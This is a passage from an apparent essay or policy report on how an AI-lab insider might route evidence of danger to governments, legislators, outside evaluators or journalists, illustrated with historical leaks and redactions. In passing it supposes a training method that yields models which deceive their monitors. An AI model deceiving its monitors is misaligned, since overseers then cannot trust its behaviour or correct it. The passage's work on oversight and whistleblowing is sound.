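O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government share warnings with close intelligence partners such as Britain and Australia, or through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They also point to the annual declarations that countries make under the Biological Weapons Convention. Such assurances between rivals have limits, since the Soviet Union belonged to the convention while it ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program.

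Governments could share evidence about loss of control much more widely than evidence about weapons. If a common training method produces models that deceive their monitors, every government has reason to want every laboratory to know. The employee can't arrange this sharing herself, but she can write her report so that officials can share it, describing the behaviour on one page and the method on another.

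### Legislators

Several recipients fall between the regulator and the public and can do some of what each does. Legislators can demand documents, question executives under oath and change the law, but they need specific information. Representative Ted Lieu told *Politico* in 2024 that being scared of frontier models was not enough for legislation and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm" (quoted in O'Brien and colleagues).

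They may soon be more willing to use these powers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The form of these investigations is still unclear, because some new committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that would reduce their authority.

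The federal bill would protect reports to any member of Congress. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term, so an employee should ask a lawyer whether a senator counts. Committees that handle intelligence have secure rooms and cleared staff, but most legislators have neither, and they gain attention by speaking publicly. They are also hard to punish for what they reveal. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected what he did there. Legislators are therefore good recipients for evidence that a company ignored a danger, but not for a list of unrepaired flaws.

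Legislators can also be too secretive. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, and the Senate released no full record of them. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize this secrecy in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They think it helped to stall legislation because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. A committee can avoid disclosing too much or too little by examining the evidence in private and then publishing its conclusions.

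### Outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR can establish whether the insider is right, which few legislators or journalists could do alone, and can publish the finding without the method. But it can't compel a developer to give it access.

No American provision in the table lists evaluators among the protected recipients, so an employee who approaches one relies on her company's policy for protection. The evaluators' own staff are also exposed. Gitau and colleagues explain that researchers who test a model under an unpaid partnership are probably neither employees nor contractors of the developer, and so would fall outside the federal bill, even though they might be the first to see that a company had hidden a bad result. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. European law already protects a much wider range of people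 who learn of a breach through their work.

O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle disputes between an evaluator and a company over how serious a finding is. A government coordinator could settle them by repeating the test.

An insider can also get an outside opinion without revealing confidential information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helped produce Gitau and colleagues' analysis, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts. The insider and the service choose the experts together. The employee could ask whether success against fourteen of twenty practice networks, described in general terms, would worry a specialist. This would guard against the unilateralist's curse, though the expert couldn't judge the quality of the test without seeing it.

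### Journalists who agree to redact

A journalist can reach the public and needs no permission from a company or a government. Good journalists check what they receive and leave out what would do harm. In 2013 American officials asked *The New York Times* and ProPublica not to publish an article on how the NSA defeats encryption, because foreign targets might change their methods. The two organisations removed some specific facts and published the rest. The public learned that the capability existed, and most of the details stayed secret.

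Such a promise is only as reliable as the people who hold the documents. In 2010, several newspapers removed the names of vulnerable people from American diplomatic cables they had received from WikiLeaks. The following year, two *Guardian* journalists printed a password in a book, believing it had expired. The password opened a complete copy of the cables that was already circulating on the internet, and soon anyone could read every name.

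An insider who goes to a journalist can reduce this risk by showing documents instead of handing them over, or by letting a specialist confirm them in the journalist's presence. She should agree with the journalist on what to leave out before she reveals it, because she can't enforce the agreement afterwards. She should also expect her employer to try to identify her, and none of the American whistleblower laws in the table would protect her. The journalist may refuse to name her, but if only forty people saw the test results, the company may be able to identify her without the journalist's help.
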